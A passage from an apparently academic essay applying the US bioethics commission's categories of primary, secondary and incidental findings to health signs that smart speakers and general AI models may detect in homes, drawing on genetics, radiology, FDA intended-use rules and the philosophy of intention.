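- a company has devices in 10 million homes (N);
- a certain medical emergency happens in 1 home in 10,000 each year (p = 0.0001);
- the software detects 90 percent of these emergencies (sensitivity, s = 0.9);
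- 0.1 percent of the unaffected homes have a false alarm each year (f = 0.001).

For simplicity, no home has more than one alert a year.

| Quantity | Formula | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | N × p | 1,000 |
| True detections | N × p × s | 900 |
| Missed emergencies | N × p × (1 − s) | 100 |
| False alarms | N × (1 − p) × f | 9,999 |
| Positive predictive value | ps ÷ [ps + (1 − p)f] | 8.3% |

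The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. Here it is 900 out of 10,899, or about 1 in 12. The number of homes cancels out of the formula, so selling more devices produces more true detections and more false alarms without changing that share.

A given household has a 9 in 100,000 chance of a true detection in a year, so a detection would come as a surprise to it, but the company can expect two or three every day across all its devices. If emergencies in different homes are independent, the chance that the company goes a whole year without a true detection is (1 − ps)^N, which is effectively zero.

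The company knows roughly how many homes will be affected, but not which ones. An alert from a particular bedroom is probably wrong. The company can therefore predict its detections far better than it can draw a reliable conclusion about a person from any one of them.

A company can predict false alarms as confidently as real emergencies, so one that foresees 900 real emergencies should also foresee needlessly frightening about 10,000 households. False alarms can also lead to physical harm. The commission gave the hypothetical example of a man whose scan showed a nodule in his lung. A biopsy caused a collapsed lung and then a cardiac arrest, which left him with permanent brain damage. The nodule was benign. Most false alarms from a speaker would do far less damage.

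The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the condition is. With the same software in the same number of homes, the results would be:

| Homes affected per 10,000 each year | True detections | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| 10 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 100 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |

For the rarest condition, the software would need a false alarm rate of about 9 per 100,000 homes a year before half of its alerts were correct. Showing that a real detector was this good would be difficult. The agonal breathing detector built by Chan and colleagues, for example, gave no false alarms in 164 hours of home recordings once its filter required a third breath. If false alarms occur at random, that result is statistically compatible with about one every 55 hours, or roughly 50 a year in a bedroom where the device listens for eight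 hours a night, compared with the 0.001 a year used in the illustration.

Designers also could not rely on a small trial to learn what the device will detect. In a one-year trial with 1,000 homes, the expected number of true detections is 0.09, so there is a 91 percent chance of seeing none. They would need about 33,000 homes for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Before the device goes on sale, they would have to rely on medical statistics and laboratory tests. The commission's low bar is sensible because designers can know that a detection is possible long before they observe one in a home.

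### Knowledge that arrives later

The commission asked what practitioners knew at the time of the test. A speaker that listens every night in effect runs a new test each time, so the classification has to apply to each detection and not to the device as a whole. Suppose researchers discover in June that a certain breathing pattern is an early sign of a disease. The finding is unanticipatable if the speaker recorded the pattern in March, but anticipatable if it records the pattern in July.

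Geneticists have dealt with this problem for years, because they often learn what a variant means long after the test. *Recontacting in medical genetics* describes a working group that distinguished reanalysing old data from reinterpreting an existing result. The group found no duty for laboratories to reanalyse stored sequences whenever new knowledge appears. But if experts reclassify a variant that a laboratory has already found, it is good practice for the laboratory to send the doctor a new report. European guidelines quoted in *Recontacting patients in clinical genetics services* similarly make the laboratory responsible for contacting the referring doctors once it or the expert community has reclassified a variant.

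For a home device, reinterpretation would mean learning that an existing log entry, such as "snoring with pauses", means something new. Running new software over stored audio would be reanalysis, which is a form of looking and so raises the question of what the company is aiming to find. A company that keeps only the labels can reinterpret them but cannot reanalyse the audio.

The genetic guidance is less settled in practice than it sounds. The review *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation* found that professional recommendations still differ on who is responsible. *Attitudes toward uncertain results from prenatal exome sequencing* reports a survey of healthcare professionals who work with pregnant women, in which only 21.4 percent said they would recontact patients about a variant reclassified many years after the test.

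A finding can also lose its significance as knowledge advances. *Recontacting in clinical practice* describes a BRCA1 variant that experts had considered harmful. After they reclassified it, a UK professional body issued an alert to trace the people who had tested positive for it. A speaker company could likewise learn that a sound it had treated as a warning sign was harmless.

The comparison with genetics is limited because home recordings usually lose their medical value quickly, whereas a person's inherited genome stays largely the same for life. A cough recorded two years ago may have gone within a week. The exception is gradual change such as cognitive decline, where old recordings show what used to be normal for that person.

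Software updates can change what the device can do, even if medical knowledge stays the same. A speaker that could not recognise a fall when the family bought it may be able to after an update. Matsui and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a laboratory starts using a new or upgraded analyser and its staff can hardly anticipate every additional finding. They assign the laboratory a weaker duty to disclose these findings than to disclose findings it looked for.

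A speaker company that writes its own update has less excuse than the laboratory, because it is more like the analyser's manufacturer. It can test the update on recordings of coughs, falls and other sounds before release. A company that replaces its software with an outside supplier's general model is more like the laboratory, since it did not build the model and may know little about its training, but it can still run the same tests.

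A user's report can make later detections foreseeable. Suppose a customer writes that the speaker commented on her father's slurred speech, and that he turned out to be having a stroke. Even if nobody at the company knew that the model could recognise this, they can't call the next such detection unforeseen. If the company adopted the approach in the Code of Federal Regulations, it would count as knowing once the message reached someone able to understand it, or once a careful investigation would have revealed its importance, even if no senior manager had read it.

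Bunnik and colleagues describe a Dutch research centre where an expert panel drew up a list of fairly common findings that the centre reports to participants and another of findings that it deliberately does not report. If something rare and unexpected appears, the panel meets to decide what to do. A speaker company could do the same. With 10 million devices, it would probably soon become familiar with even rare events, because one that affects 1 home in 10,000 a year would happen about 19 times a week.

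### What remains unforeseen with a general model

Tests with a single result produce few surprises. The commission gave pregnancy and HIV tests as examples, because they report only what the person wanted to know. A detector trained to recognise only snoring is similar. Its designers chose that label, so they cannot be surprised when the detector produces it, although they may later learn that the snoring means something they did not expect.

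A general model, by contrast, may comment on almost anything it can hear or see, so its designers know that it might say something about someone's health. That knowledge is too vague to make a finding anticipatable. Designers need to know of a particular kind of finding, such as slurred speech that suggests a stroke. Otherwise, every health finding from a general model would be anticipatable. The commission's treatment of 23andMe supports this requirement, because the company's general expectation of new genetic links did not make each link anticipatable.

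Many of the things a home assistant might detect are anticipatable. Engineers know that a microphone picks up slurred speech, and doctors know that slurred speech can be a sign of stroke. The only uncertainty is whether the model can connect the two, and designers can test that by playing it recordings. If the standard is what a competent team would have found out, most signs of well-known illnesses are anticipatable, even if the company never listed them.

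Designers would still be unable to anticipate some findings. A model might detect a feature of someone's voice or movement that no researcher has yet linked to a disease. It might also combine observations that mean little separately, such as footsteps at night, repeated questions and a change in what someone asks to buy. Designers can test for familiar combinations, but there are far too many possible combinations to test them all. Findings from combinations are harder to classify as foreseeable or unforeseeable, because each observation could be a known sign of a known illness even if nobody had considered what they would suggest together.

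A general model can also make errors that its designers did not predict, such as reporting signs of illness to a healthy person for no identifiable reason. The designers know that some errors will happen but cannot list them all in advance.

At the Dutch centre, the panel discusses an unexpected finding before anyone tells the participant. A home device may not allow for this. The commission noted that medical apps on phones often return information automatically, which leaves no room for individual discretion. A general model that speaks directly to a household could likewise report an unforeseen finding before anyone at the company has a chance to assess it, unless its designers had already decided what the model should do when it detects something they had not anticipated.

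## When a device counts as looking for something

A company can know that its speaker will pick up snoring and still have no interest in anyone's sleep. The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues counts a finding as sought only if a practitioner aimed at it, but nobody in the bedroom is a practitioner trying to detect snoring. The couple want music, the company wants a working product, and the software does what its training and instructions lead it to do.

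### Whose aim counts

The household seems the natural choice, since the device serves the people who live there. The commission sometimes reasoned this way. It noted that a customer who mainly wants one blood result may buy a whole panel because the panel costs less, and it treated the extra results as incidental or secondary even though the company had listed every test.

But a finding that one person deliberately looked for is not incidental just because another person had no interest in it. Patients may never ask a laboratory to check the genes on the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics list, but the commission still called the results secondary. Likewise, if a company installed a detector to find snoring, a snoring alert is not incidental, even for a couple who only want music.

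The model is a weaker candidate because it cannot take responsibility for planning what happens to a result or for asking the lodger's permission, and we classify findings mainly to work out who should have done these things. People speak of a model's goals, and training makes some outputs more likely than others, but what a model tends to report is useful mostly as evidence of what its developers and operators wanted.

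Whether a finding was sought should depend on the aims of the people who decide which signs the software will pick out and what happens when it finds one. These people usually work for the company, but they can also be members of the household. Only one party needs to have the aim, so if one partner leaves a recorder running to find out whether the other stops breathing at night, the result is a sought finding even if the recorder's manufacturer never thought about sleep.

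Thomas Donaldson, a business ethicist who spoke to the commission, offered another way to decide what counts as incidental for consumer products. He said a company might hold important information that was "incidental to the contractual arrangement" because the customer had not contracted to receive it. This is a reasonable way to ask what a company owes its customers. But it would be too generous as a test of what a device is looking for, because a company could make any finding incidental by leaving the search out of the contract.

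The aim also has to concern the finding. Software can search for a sound without anyone wanting to use it to learn about a person's health. So a home device counts as looking for a finding only if someone who controls the software set it up to produce that kind of conclusion about people, either as its main job or as an extra.

### Six designs for the same speaker

The table applies this test to the same snoring, with the same pauses, in the same bedroom.

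| Design | Who is looking, and for what | Kind of finding | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A snoring alert that the user switched on | The user and the company, for snoring | Primary | Apnoea is incidental if the alert covers only snoring |
| 2. The same detector, run by the maker without being asked | The company, for snoring | Secondary | Incidental if the maker uses the output only for something unrelated to health |
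| 3. A label that only helps speech recognition ignore noise | The company, for noise to remove | Incidental, anticipatable, if anyone draws a health conclusion at all | Secondary once the company uses the labels to learn about sleep |
| 4. A general model told to report anything notable | Whoever wrote the instruction, for anything of interest | Discovery | Incidental if the instruction covers only other matters, such as break-ins |
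| 5. A general model that notices while answering a request | Nobody | Incidental, anticipatable for known signs of illness | Secondary if training or instructions call for health remarks |
| 6. Stored recordings searched later with a new method | Whoever runs the new search | Secondary | Incidental if the new search has another purpose |

An alert that the user switched on is the easiest to classify, but it can still produce an incidental finding. If the software logs only snoring, and the user notices gaps in the log and wonders about apnoea, the alert was not meant to detect the apnoea. The snorer may also be the user's partner, who never switched anything on. That affects whose permission the user should have asked for, but the user was still looking for snoring.

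In the noise-label design, the company trains software to recognise snores because they interfere with voice commands. *Lessons learned from unsolicited findings in clinical exome sequencing of 16,482 individuals* (van der Schoot, Haer-Wigman and colleagues, 2021) describes a close parallel at a Dutch laboratory. Staff looking for the cause of a baby's skin disease examined a list of skin genes. The list included GJB2 because some variants of it cause a disorder affecting both skin and hearing. The baby had different variants, which are associated with a mild inherited deafness. Although the laboratory had examined the gene on purpose, it counted the deafness result as unsolicited because it had chosen the gene for its connection with skin. A company that labels snoring as noise is in much the same position, but this changes if it starts counting the labels to see how people sleep.

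An instruction to report anything notable makes the speaker more like the whole-body "wellness scan". The company can't later say that a comment on somebody's breathing fell outside the device's purpose, because the instruction covered such comments. A broad interest is harder to classify than an explicit instruction to report everything notable. In one of the commission's hypothetical cases, researchers mainly interested in fertility sequence a woman's whole genome because they are also interested in a wide range of variants, and they learn that she carries the gene for Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal childhood disorder. The commission gave the case as an example of findings that are "incidental or secondary", without choosing between the terms. The researchers' broad interest makes the result seem more like something they were looking for, but being interested in many variants is not the same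 as setting out to find every disease.

The detector that the maker runs unasked is more contentious. Running it is still a search, although the company might object that no medical body recommended one. The lack of a recommendation only removes the search's usual justification. The commission expected some anticipatable incidental findings to become secondary ones as expert panels told practitioners to look for them. A company that turns on a snoring detector also changes snoring from an incidental finding to a secondary one, but on its own authority.

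The company might also object that the detector alerts nobody and only writes to a log. In that case, there may be detections but no finding yet. If the company later opens the log to see who might have apnoea, the result is something it looked for.

A better objection is that the detector may not be there for health reasons. Suppose the speaker turns the music down when it detects snoring, because snoring means someone has fallen asleep. The detector's code and label could be identical to those in a health product, but this use is much closer to noise removal. The classification therefore depends on facts about the company that nobody can learn from the detector alone.

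### Whether findings pop out of the data

Mildred Cho, a bioethicist at Stanford University, questioned whether genomic findings are ever accidental. In April 2013 she told the commission that the idea of data "popping out at you" doesn't reflect how people analyse genomes. Someone has to interpret the data, and there is so much of it that someone has to decide what to look for.

The procedure in genome laboratories supports her. One person's genome differs from a reference genome at about 3 million places, far too many for anyone to read. *Best practices for the interpretation and reporting of clinical whole genome sequencing* (Austin-Tse, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways of reducing the number. With filtering, software outputs only the variants that meet set criteria, and prioritisation determines the order in which staff see them. Whoever sets the criteria therefore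 largely decides what staff can come across. The paper still separates variants that laboratories discover unintentionally from those they deliberately screen for.

*So rare we need to hunt for them* asked the leaders of large sequencing projects in Heidelberg about incidental findings. The projects had sequenced 1,429 genomes and 2,748 exomes (the parts of the genome that code for proteins) and had produced none. A literature search found 538 articles, of which only nine gave evidence that such findings occur. The paper concludes that filters remove them, and that ethicists should be debating whether to search for harmful variants deliberately.

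The Heidelberg result is hard to generalize because about 94 percent of the sequences came from cancer projects. These projects typically compare a tumour with the same patient's normal tissue and look only at the differences. This discards inherited variants, which are the ones that would show a risk of some other disease.

The Dutch laboratory provides a better test, because it recorded results from 16,482 patients with many kinds of illness. It made unsolicited findings in 95 of them (1 in 174), so incidental findings do occur in genetics but are uncommon. The rate depended largely on which genes the staff examined. When they examined only the genes linked to the patient's condition, they made such a finding in 4 of 14,549 patients (0.03 percent), compared with 91 of 8,815 (1.03 percent) when they examined all known disease genes or the whole exome.

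A deliberate search finds more. In *Secondary Findings from Exome Sequencing of a Greek Cohort*, Kostoulas, Sesse and colleagues (2025) checked 280 people for variants in 81 genes recommended by the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, and found a harmful or probably harmful variant in 12 of them (4.3 percent). In the Dutch group, 0.59 percent of the patients who had the wider analysis had an unsolicited finding in a gene on the College's earlier list of 59. The comparison is rough because the lists and populations differ and 12 people is a small number, but the gap is large.

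The two papers would also classify some of the same results differently. *So rare we need to hunt for them* discusses a study in which Yang and colleagues reported 30 "incidental" findings in 250 patients. Their filter had kept 400 to 700 variants of possible clinical importance for each patient. According to the paper, this makes the findings secondary, because it means the researchers had actively searched for them and could have expected them. By that reasoning, most of the Dutch laboratory's unsolicited findings would be secondary too.

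The Dutch usage fits the commission's scheme better, because being able to expect a result doesn't show that anyone was aiming at it. The laboratory generally widened its analysis because a narrow one had failed to explain the patient's illness, so the wide filter still served the original aim. If staff had kept extra variants out of curiosity about other diseases, they would have been aiming at those variants too. Software in a home can also have a wide filter either because its task requires one or because somebody wants to see what else it catches.

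Cho's point applies almost completely to a detector trained for one sound. A company that has collected examples of snoring and trained software on them can hardly claim that it detected snoring without looking for it.

Her point applies less well when people or general models process the sound. Anyone can recognize a snore without searching for it, which isn't true of a mutation in a genome. An employee checking transcripts against recordings, for example, might happen to hear a sleeper gasp. A general model is closer to this employee than to a genome filter, because it can describe sounds that nobody specified in advance. Its developers choose the training data and its operator writes the instructions, but the model can mention snoring even if neither of them chose it as a target.

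The rarity argument doesn't apply well to home assistants, because a harmful variant may be a change to a single letter among 3 billion, whereas snoring is loud and can go on for hours. The effect of filtering does carry over. A speaker that discards everything that doesn't follow the wake word will pick up very little about the couple's sleep, however loudly they snore. A company therefore has a lot of control over how many incidental findings it makes, as the Dutch laboratory could have by using a narrow panel.

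### What comes into view

A microphone is more like a medical scan than like genome sequencing. A scan shows everything in its field of view, whichever organ the doctor wanted to see, and a smart speaker that records a request in the bedroom also records whatever else is audible. If one partner asks for the time and a general-purpose model replies that someone nearby seems to be struggling to breathe, the gasps are like a kidney mass that shows up on a scan of a neighbouring organ.

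*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* notes that doctors seldom order a scan to look for an adrenal mass, yet radiologists routinely check scans for every possible abnormality. If those checks counted as a search, radiology would have almost no incidental findings. The commission still called the kidney mass incidental because the scan was for the colon. Reading a scan carefully is part of doing the original job well, not a separate search, and a general model's ordinary ability to interpret background sound shouldn't count as a search for illness either.

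The line between looking for something and coming across it isn't sharp. Peter Bandettini, a brain-imaging researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health, told the commission that finding more by looking harder is "a continuum". The number of findings in a set of scans also depends on what the radiologists write down. *Report-Documented Frequency and Spectrum of Incidental Findings on Emergency Abdominopelvic Computed Tomography*, a study from Saudi Arabia, relied on the radiologists' reports and found incidental findings in 19.6 percent of 705 scans. This is well below the commission's estimate for abdominal scans, though differences between the patients may explain some of the gap.

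The most useful question for the general model is whether the remark would have appeared if nobody had made a choice about health remarks. Suppose the company instructs the model in every request to mention any sign that someone is unwell. The model then checks each request for illness, and what it reports is a secondary finding. The same is true if developers rewarded the model during training for pointing out symptoms. If the instruction covers only emergencies, the company sought a remark about choking, but a remark about ordinary snoring is still incidental.

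A company can test part of this by running the model on the same recordings with and without the instruction. The effect of training is much harder to isolate. A general model learns from so much material that its developers may not know which of it led to a particular remark, so some cases will stay uncertain.

Other results appear only when someone decides to measure them. *Exchange of Quantitative Computed Tomography Assessed Body Composition Data Using Fast Healthcare* describes software that measures features too complicated for radiologists to extract from a scan, such as the volume of muscle in the abdomen. A radiologist might notice a mass while reading the scan, but not a muscle volume. The apnoea-hypopnoea index is similar. A model could pick up a gasp while answering a question, but a rate of 18 breathing events an hour requires a count over the whole night. If a speaker produces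 that number, someone almost certainly built it to do so.

### Searching existing scans and recordings

Software that measures muscle on old scans is part of a growing practice called opportunistic screening. *Coronary artery calcium score*, a review of one use of it, defines the practice as detecting disease or risk factors with examinations done primarily for another purpose. Calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of heart disease, can show up on any CT scan that includes part of the heart. In 2023, US patients had about 24.5 million CT scans covering the chest, not counting dedicated heart scans, and about 30 million of the abdomen and pelvis, which normally include the bottom of the heart.

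Researchers have used the method to look for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. *Opportunistic computed tomography (CT) assessment of osteoporosis in patients undergoing transcatheter aortic* reports that AI software found osteoporosis in 43 percent of 207 patients scanned to plan a heart valve replacement. *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis and bone*, a review, describes a trial of a tool called Rho, which flagged 655 of 987 patients with a positive predictive value of 74 percent for low bone density. Of the patients whose radiologists reported the flag, 12 percent were newly diagnosed with osteoporosis, compared with 5 percent of the comparison group.

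These are secondary findings in the commission's sense. The valve patients came for heart care, and the software was deliberately used to measure their bones. The results aren't incidental just because the patients were surprised or the scans already existed. The benefit to patients may be a good reason to carry out the search, but it doesn't affect the classification either.

*Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* describes a similar change with electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. A doctor may order one because a patient has chest pain. If software then checks the same recording for unrelated disease, the visit can become opportunistic screening that the patient neither understood nor agreed to.

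The delay can be much longer. *Dynamic Oculomics for Diagnostic Monitoring* discusses eye photographs that are taken to check for diabetic eye disease and that software may later analyse for signs of heart disease or cognitive decline. With repeated monitoring, an alert could appear long after the original appointment.

The commission classed the health risks that 23andMe found in old customers' data, using newly discovered genetic links, as unanticipatable incidental findings. This example suggests that if a speaker company ran a new apnoea detector over last year's recordings, any apnoea it found would also be incidental, even though this looks like a clear case of a sought finding.

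In the example, the company could have told the customer beforehand only about results that were foreseeable when the sample was taken. But it later chose to test for the new link, so it was looking for that link in the new analysis. Likewise, a company can look for apnoea in old recordings even if nobody could have foreseen that result when the smart speaker made them. "Secondary" is the best label for the result because the company originally collected the recordings for another reason, although "primary" would also be defensible if the whole purpose of the new search is to find apnoea.

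When the company goes back to old recordings, it isn't always looking for what it finds. If it replays them to improve its speech recognition and a reviewer hears someone choking, the finding is incidental.

### What a stated purpose can and cannot settle

Keepsake ultrasounds of a fetus can reveal anomalies even when the company sells them only as entertainment. The commission added that technicians vary in expertise and that newer machines can display structures nobody could previously identify, so it may be unclear whether something unusual on the screen matters.

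If the technician only wants an attractive picture, an anomaly is incidental. But ultrasound can't produce a picture of a baby without showing some of its anatomy. The company's statement may be honest about its aim and still mislead parents about what they might learn.

Some of these companies explain in advance how they will tell parents about anything abnormal. Planning for an incidental finding shouldn't count as evidence that a company is looking for abnormalities. Otherwise, companies could protect their claim to be uninterested in health by refusing to prepare. Training technicians to check the spine or heart, or advertising the session as reassurance that the baby is healthy, should count as such evidence. The commission noted that courts might look beyond a company's written terms to its advertising and decide that customers are entitled to more results than the terms list.

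A speaker company could use the same disclaimer, but it would be less convincing if the speaker counted breathing events. A fetal portrait can't avoid showing the body, but a speaker can play music without counting pauses in snoring. When a product has a function that its stated purpose doesn't need, that function is usually better evidence of the company's aim than the stated purpose is.

### Evidence of aim

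US regulators of medical devices also have to infer a company's purpose from evidence. eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations, refers to the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Their statements, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances of its distribution can show that intent. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021), a law firm's summary, lists further kinds of evidence, including directions to sales staff, internal documents and claims the company never made publicly.

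The rule wasn't written to sort incidental findings from sought ones, but the same sort of evidence would help with a home device.

| Evidence | Suggests a search for illness | Suggests another purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | "Apnoea" or "wheeze", with examples checked by doctors | "Speech" and "everything else" |
| Detection threshold | Low, to miss as few ill people as possible | At a level that stops the software from discarding speech |
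| Alerts and storage | A health message, or nightly totals for each person | No alert, and deletion once the speaker has answered |
| Instructions to a general model | Mention any sign of illness | Answer the question |
| Marketing | Reassurance about an older parent's health | Music and general questions |
| Performance targets | Agreement with a sleep-laboratory test | Fewer mistakes in transcribing speech |

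Most of these items are weak evidence on their own but more persuasive together. A "snoring" label could serve noise removal as well as health monitoring, and an engineer may have left a threshold at its default setting. But if a company labels snoring, keeps a nightly total for each sleeper and measures its success against a sleep-laboratory test, it would struggle to argue that it only wanted cleaner audio.

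Highly specific design choices can show what a device is looking for, even without other evidence. The University of Washington's agonal breathing detector has a filter that checks for three to six breaths a minute, a range that a program for removing background noise would not need. Software that compares a sleeper's breathing events with the medical cut-offs for apnoea also does something that noise removal would not require.

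Performance targets generally deserve more weight than marketing, because a company writes its advertising for customers and its targets for its own staff. A company might advertise a device only for playing music while rewarding its engineers for detecting more apnoea. A marketing department could also promise health benefits that the engineers never tried to provide. That advertisement would be misleading, but it would still be evidence that the company wanted customers to rely on the device for health.

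The evidence can also change over a product's life. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) states that the intended uses of a device may change after it goes on the market. A speaker might at first label snores as noise and delete the labels, then start keeping nightly totals after a software update. The microphone and detector would be unchanged, but from then on the company would be looking for something.

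If the speaker relies on another company's general model, the supplier will have some of the evidence. The supplier may have trained the model to point out symptoms, in which case someone directed a search, even if the speaker maker's own instructions never mention health. The speaker's maker can ask the supplier about this before choosing the model. It can also test the model by playing it recordings of snoring and coughing, asking only for the time, and checking how it responds.

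## Whether knowing that a detection is routine makes it sought

Suppose the maker of the couple's bedroom speaker has it label snoring only to remove noise from voice commands, and learns before launch that it will do so every night in a large share of homes. Any conclusion about a person's sleep that someone later draws from the labels would still be incidental. Calling it incidental can seem too generous to the company, which knew what the speaker would pick up, could have prevented it and sold the speaker anyway.

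### Arguments for calling routine detections sought

One argument starts from the designer's choices:

1. The designer chose the microphone, the model and the detection threshold, knowing what they would pick up.
2. Anyone who knowingly chooses the cause of a result chooses the result.
3. A result that somebody chose is a sought result.

The second premise is the weak one. If it were true, there would be no anticipatable incidental findings, because practitioners choose their tests and know what those tests can show.

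The argument that a designer seeks a detection they know to be routine is stronger when they could have chosen a model without it. Suppose two models transcribe speech equally well at the same price, but only one also labels snoring. If the designer picks that one, an interest in snoring is a likely explanation. A doctor who orders a colon scan has no such choice, because it is hard to image the colon without also imaging the organs around it.

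If a designer lowers the threshold for the wake word so that the speaker misses fewer requests, the speaker will also record more background sound by accident, including snoring. Lowering the threshold of a snoring detector mainly catches more snoring, so it is much better evidence that somebody wanted to detect snoring.

Another argument is that if the classification depends on the company's aim, the company could describe its aim narrowly to escape the duties that come with looking. This assumes that a company's own description settles what its aim was. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected that assumption when it revised its rule on the intended uses of medical products (Federal Register, 2021). It disagreed with a commenter's view that only promotional claims made in the marketplace should count as evidence of intended use, citing four dissenting Supreme Court justices who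 had pointed out in 2000 that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed". The majority in that case had left the question open.

The evasion argument also assumes that incidental findings carry few duties. The Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues wanted companies that sell tests directly to consumers to tell those consumers which kinds of findings, including anticipatable incidental ones, the company could or will discover, and which it already knows it will not disclose. The commission asked for slightly more detail about secondary findings, a "thorough description" instead of an explanation of their nature. But a company that calls its aim narrow would still have to plan for the findings it foresees and tell people about them. The worry about evasion is a good reason to impose duties for foreseeable findings, as the commission had already done, but a weaker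 reason to stop calling them incidental.

The third argument is that the people in the home cannot see the difference. If the speaker says that someone nearby seems to be struggling to breathe, the message sounds the same whether engineers spent two years developing that detection or never thought about breathing. It seems unfair for these people's protection to depend on a fact they cannot check.

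Whether a detection was sought or incidental affects a couple even if they cannot tell which it was. A company that looks for apnoea will generally test its detector and notice when an update breaks it, whereas a company whose general model once happened to mention gasping may not know whether the model will do so again. After hearing one such remark, the couple may expect a warning next time and take silence to mean that all is well. If the remark was incidental, silence is almost no evidence of that, and calling the remark sought would encourage them to rely on the silence.

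The household's ignorance is a better argument for putting the burden of proof on the company, which has the training labels, the instructions to the model and the performance targets. If the company refuses to show any of these to a regulator or an independent reviewer, it seems fair to treat its routine detections as sought by default.

### Arguments for calling them incidental

The commission classed misattributed paternity as an incidental finding even though it thought the result too likely to call unanticipated. It also defined primary and secondary findings as results that somebody "actively" seeks. By that wording, a company does not seek a result merely by knowing that it will turn up.

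This precedent fits a speaker company imperfectly, because most of the commission's practitioners use tests that somebody else designed, while a speaker company can rewrite its software whenever it likes. A transplant team, for example, cannot redesign compatibility testing so that it stops revealing family relationships. If the company could remove a health detection without losing anything and leaves it in place for years, it can no longer say that the detection just came with the product. Even so, leaving it in place shows only that the company tolerates the detection, and the company may not care whether it occurs.

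A more practical objection is that people expect a sought finding to be accurate, and expect someone to have planned what happens after an alert. A music speaker offers neither accuracy nor such a plan, so perhaps its detections should not count as sought.

In this form, the objection is backwards, because whether a company is looking for apnoea is a question of fact that does not depend on the cost of doing it properly. A company that looks for apnoea with a poor detector is still looking for it, and should improve the detector or stop looking.

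A better version of the objection is based on how many things a sensor can pick up. In *Incidental Findings in Deep Phenotyping Research*, Kim, Hsu and colleagues discuss psychiatric studies that combine people's text messages, location and wearable-sensor data with their medical data. Each stream of data adds possible findings, so they think researchers can't realistically anticipate and discuss all of them when asking for consent. They also point out that the certainty of a finding may depend on an algorithm whose accuracy the study is still trying to measure.

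A general model in a home raises the same difficulty, because its designers can foresee that it may comment on coughing, slurred speech, falls, crying and much else. If every foreseeable comment counted as sought, the company would owe the household a tested detector and a follow-up service for each one. It could not provide these, and promising them would be worse than admitting that the comments are unreliable by-products.

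### Intended and merely foreseen effects

The remaining argument is that foreseeing a result differs from aiming at it, a distinction philosophers have debated for centuries. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, held that someone who kills an attacker in self-defence may intend only to save their own life. Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), called a consequence "directly" intentional if the prospect of it helped move the person to act, and "obliquely" intentional if the person merely thought it likely.

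Bentham's vocabulary gives some support to calling routine detections sought, since he counted foreseen consequences as intentional even when they weren't aimed at. But the commission classified findings by what a practitioner "aims to discover", which is much closer to what Bentham called direct intention.

Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), explained the difference between intending a result and only foreseeing it with two bomber pilots. One attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. The other sets out to kill the children in order to terrorise the enemy into surrender. Both pilots expect the same deaths, but the second has to work out how to make sure the children die and will reject any other plan that would cause the enemy to evacuate them first, while the first has no reason to do either.

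Companies also behave differently depending on whether they want a result or only expect it.

| What happens | If the company only foresaw findings about breathing | If the company was looking for them |
|---|---|---|
| An update stops the speaker from ever mentioning breathing | Nobody reports a fault | Engineers treat it as a fault and repair it |
| A cheaper microphone records speech just as well but misses quiet gasps | The company buys it | The company rejects it or looks for a way to compensate |
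| A rival's speaker detects more apnoea | The company carries on as before | The company tries to catch up |

The philosopher Antony Duff offered a simpler check in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990): whether the person would regard the action as a failure if the effect did not occur. For a home device, the check is whether the designer would count a missed detection as a failure of the product.

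The check gives sensible results in the easy cases. A music speaker that is asked for the time and answers without mentioning gasping in the background has worked properly, but an apnoea alert that fails to report the same gasping has not.

Other cases show that the question needs careful wording. When software removes snoring from voice commands, a missed snore is a failure because the device may misinterpret the command. But the designers expected the software only to remove a sound, not to reveal anything about the sleeper. The question should therefore be about a missed finding, not just a missed detection. It should also be about more than a single miss. The makers of a detector with 90 percent sensitivity expect it to miss one case in ten, so they would call the product a failure if it missed every case, but not each time it missed one.

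Regret is also easy to confuse with failure. If someone has a cardiac arrest beside a music speaker, its makers may wish it had raised the alarm, just as the makers of the bedside lamp may wish the lamp had. But if the speaker company then opens a fault report and assigns engineers to make sure the speaker detects the next arrest, it is now looking for cardiac arrests, even if it wasn't before.

A company might still try to describe its aim so narrowly that no finding is ever part of it. Philippa Foot considered this problem in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), using the example of a large man stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping the people behind him as the water rises. They have a stick of dynamite, and it would be absurd for them to say that they intended only to blow him to pieces and merely foresaw his death. A company would be making much the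 same excuse if it calculated how many times an hour a sleeper stops breathing, then claimed that it wanted the number but not the information about the sleeper. Philosophers have never agreed on how close two effects must be before a person who intends one also intends the other, so some cases will be borderline.

Under the traditional doctrine of double effect, which grew out of Aquinas's writing, a person who causes a foreseen but unintended harm still needs a good enough reason. A company that foresees thousands of false alarms must likewise be able to justify them, even if it never wanted the speaker to raise alarms.

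### How an incidental finding becomes a secondary one

The commission expected findings to move between its categories. It predicted that professional organisations would identify the findings that common tests are likely to produce and judge some significant and actionable enough to disclose. A number of these would then become secondary findings, which practitioners look for deliberately. The commission saw an advantage in this, because practitioners can tell people more beforehand about results they plan to look for.

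Expert approval alone does not turn an incidental finding into a secondary one. A secondary finding depends on an active search, so experts have to recommend looking and practitioners then have to look. Guidance on how to respond to a finding is not enough. For example, the Endocrine Society has guidelines on what doctors should do when they come across something on the pituitary gland, including whether and when to order more tests, but the finding is still incidental when a doctor follows them.

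The commission wanted professional groups to consider a finding's clinical significance, whether anyone can act on it, and the cost of further tests compared with their benefits. The sounds that a bedroom speaker picks up would do unevenly on these criteria:

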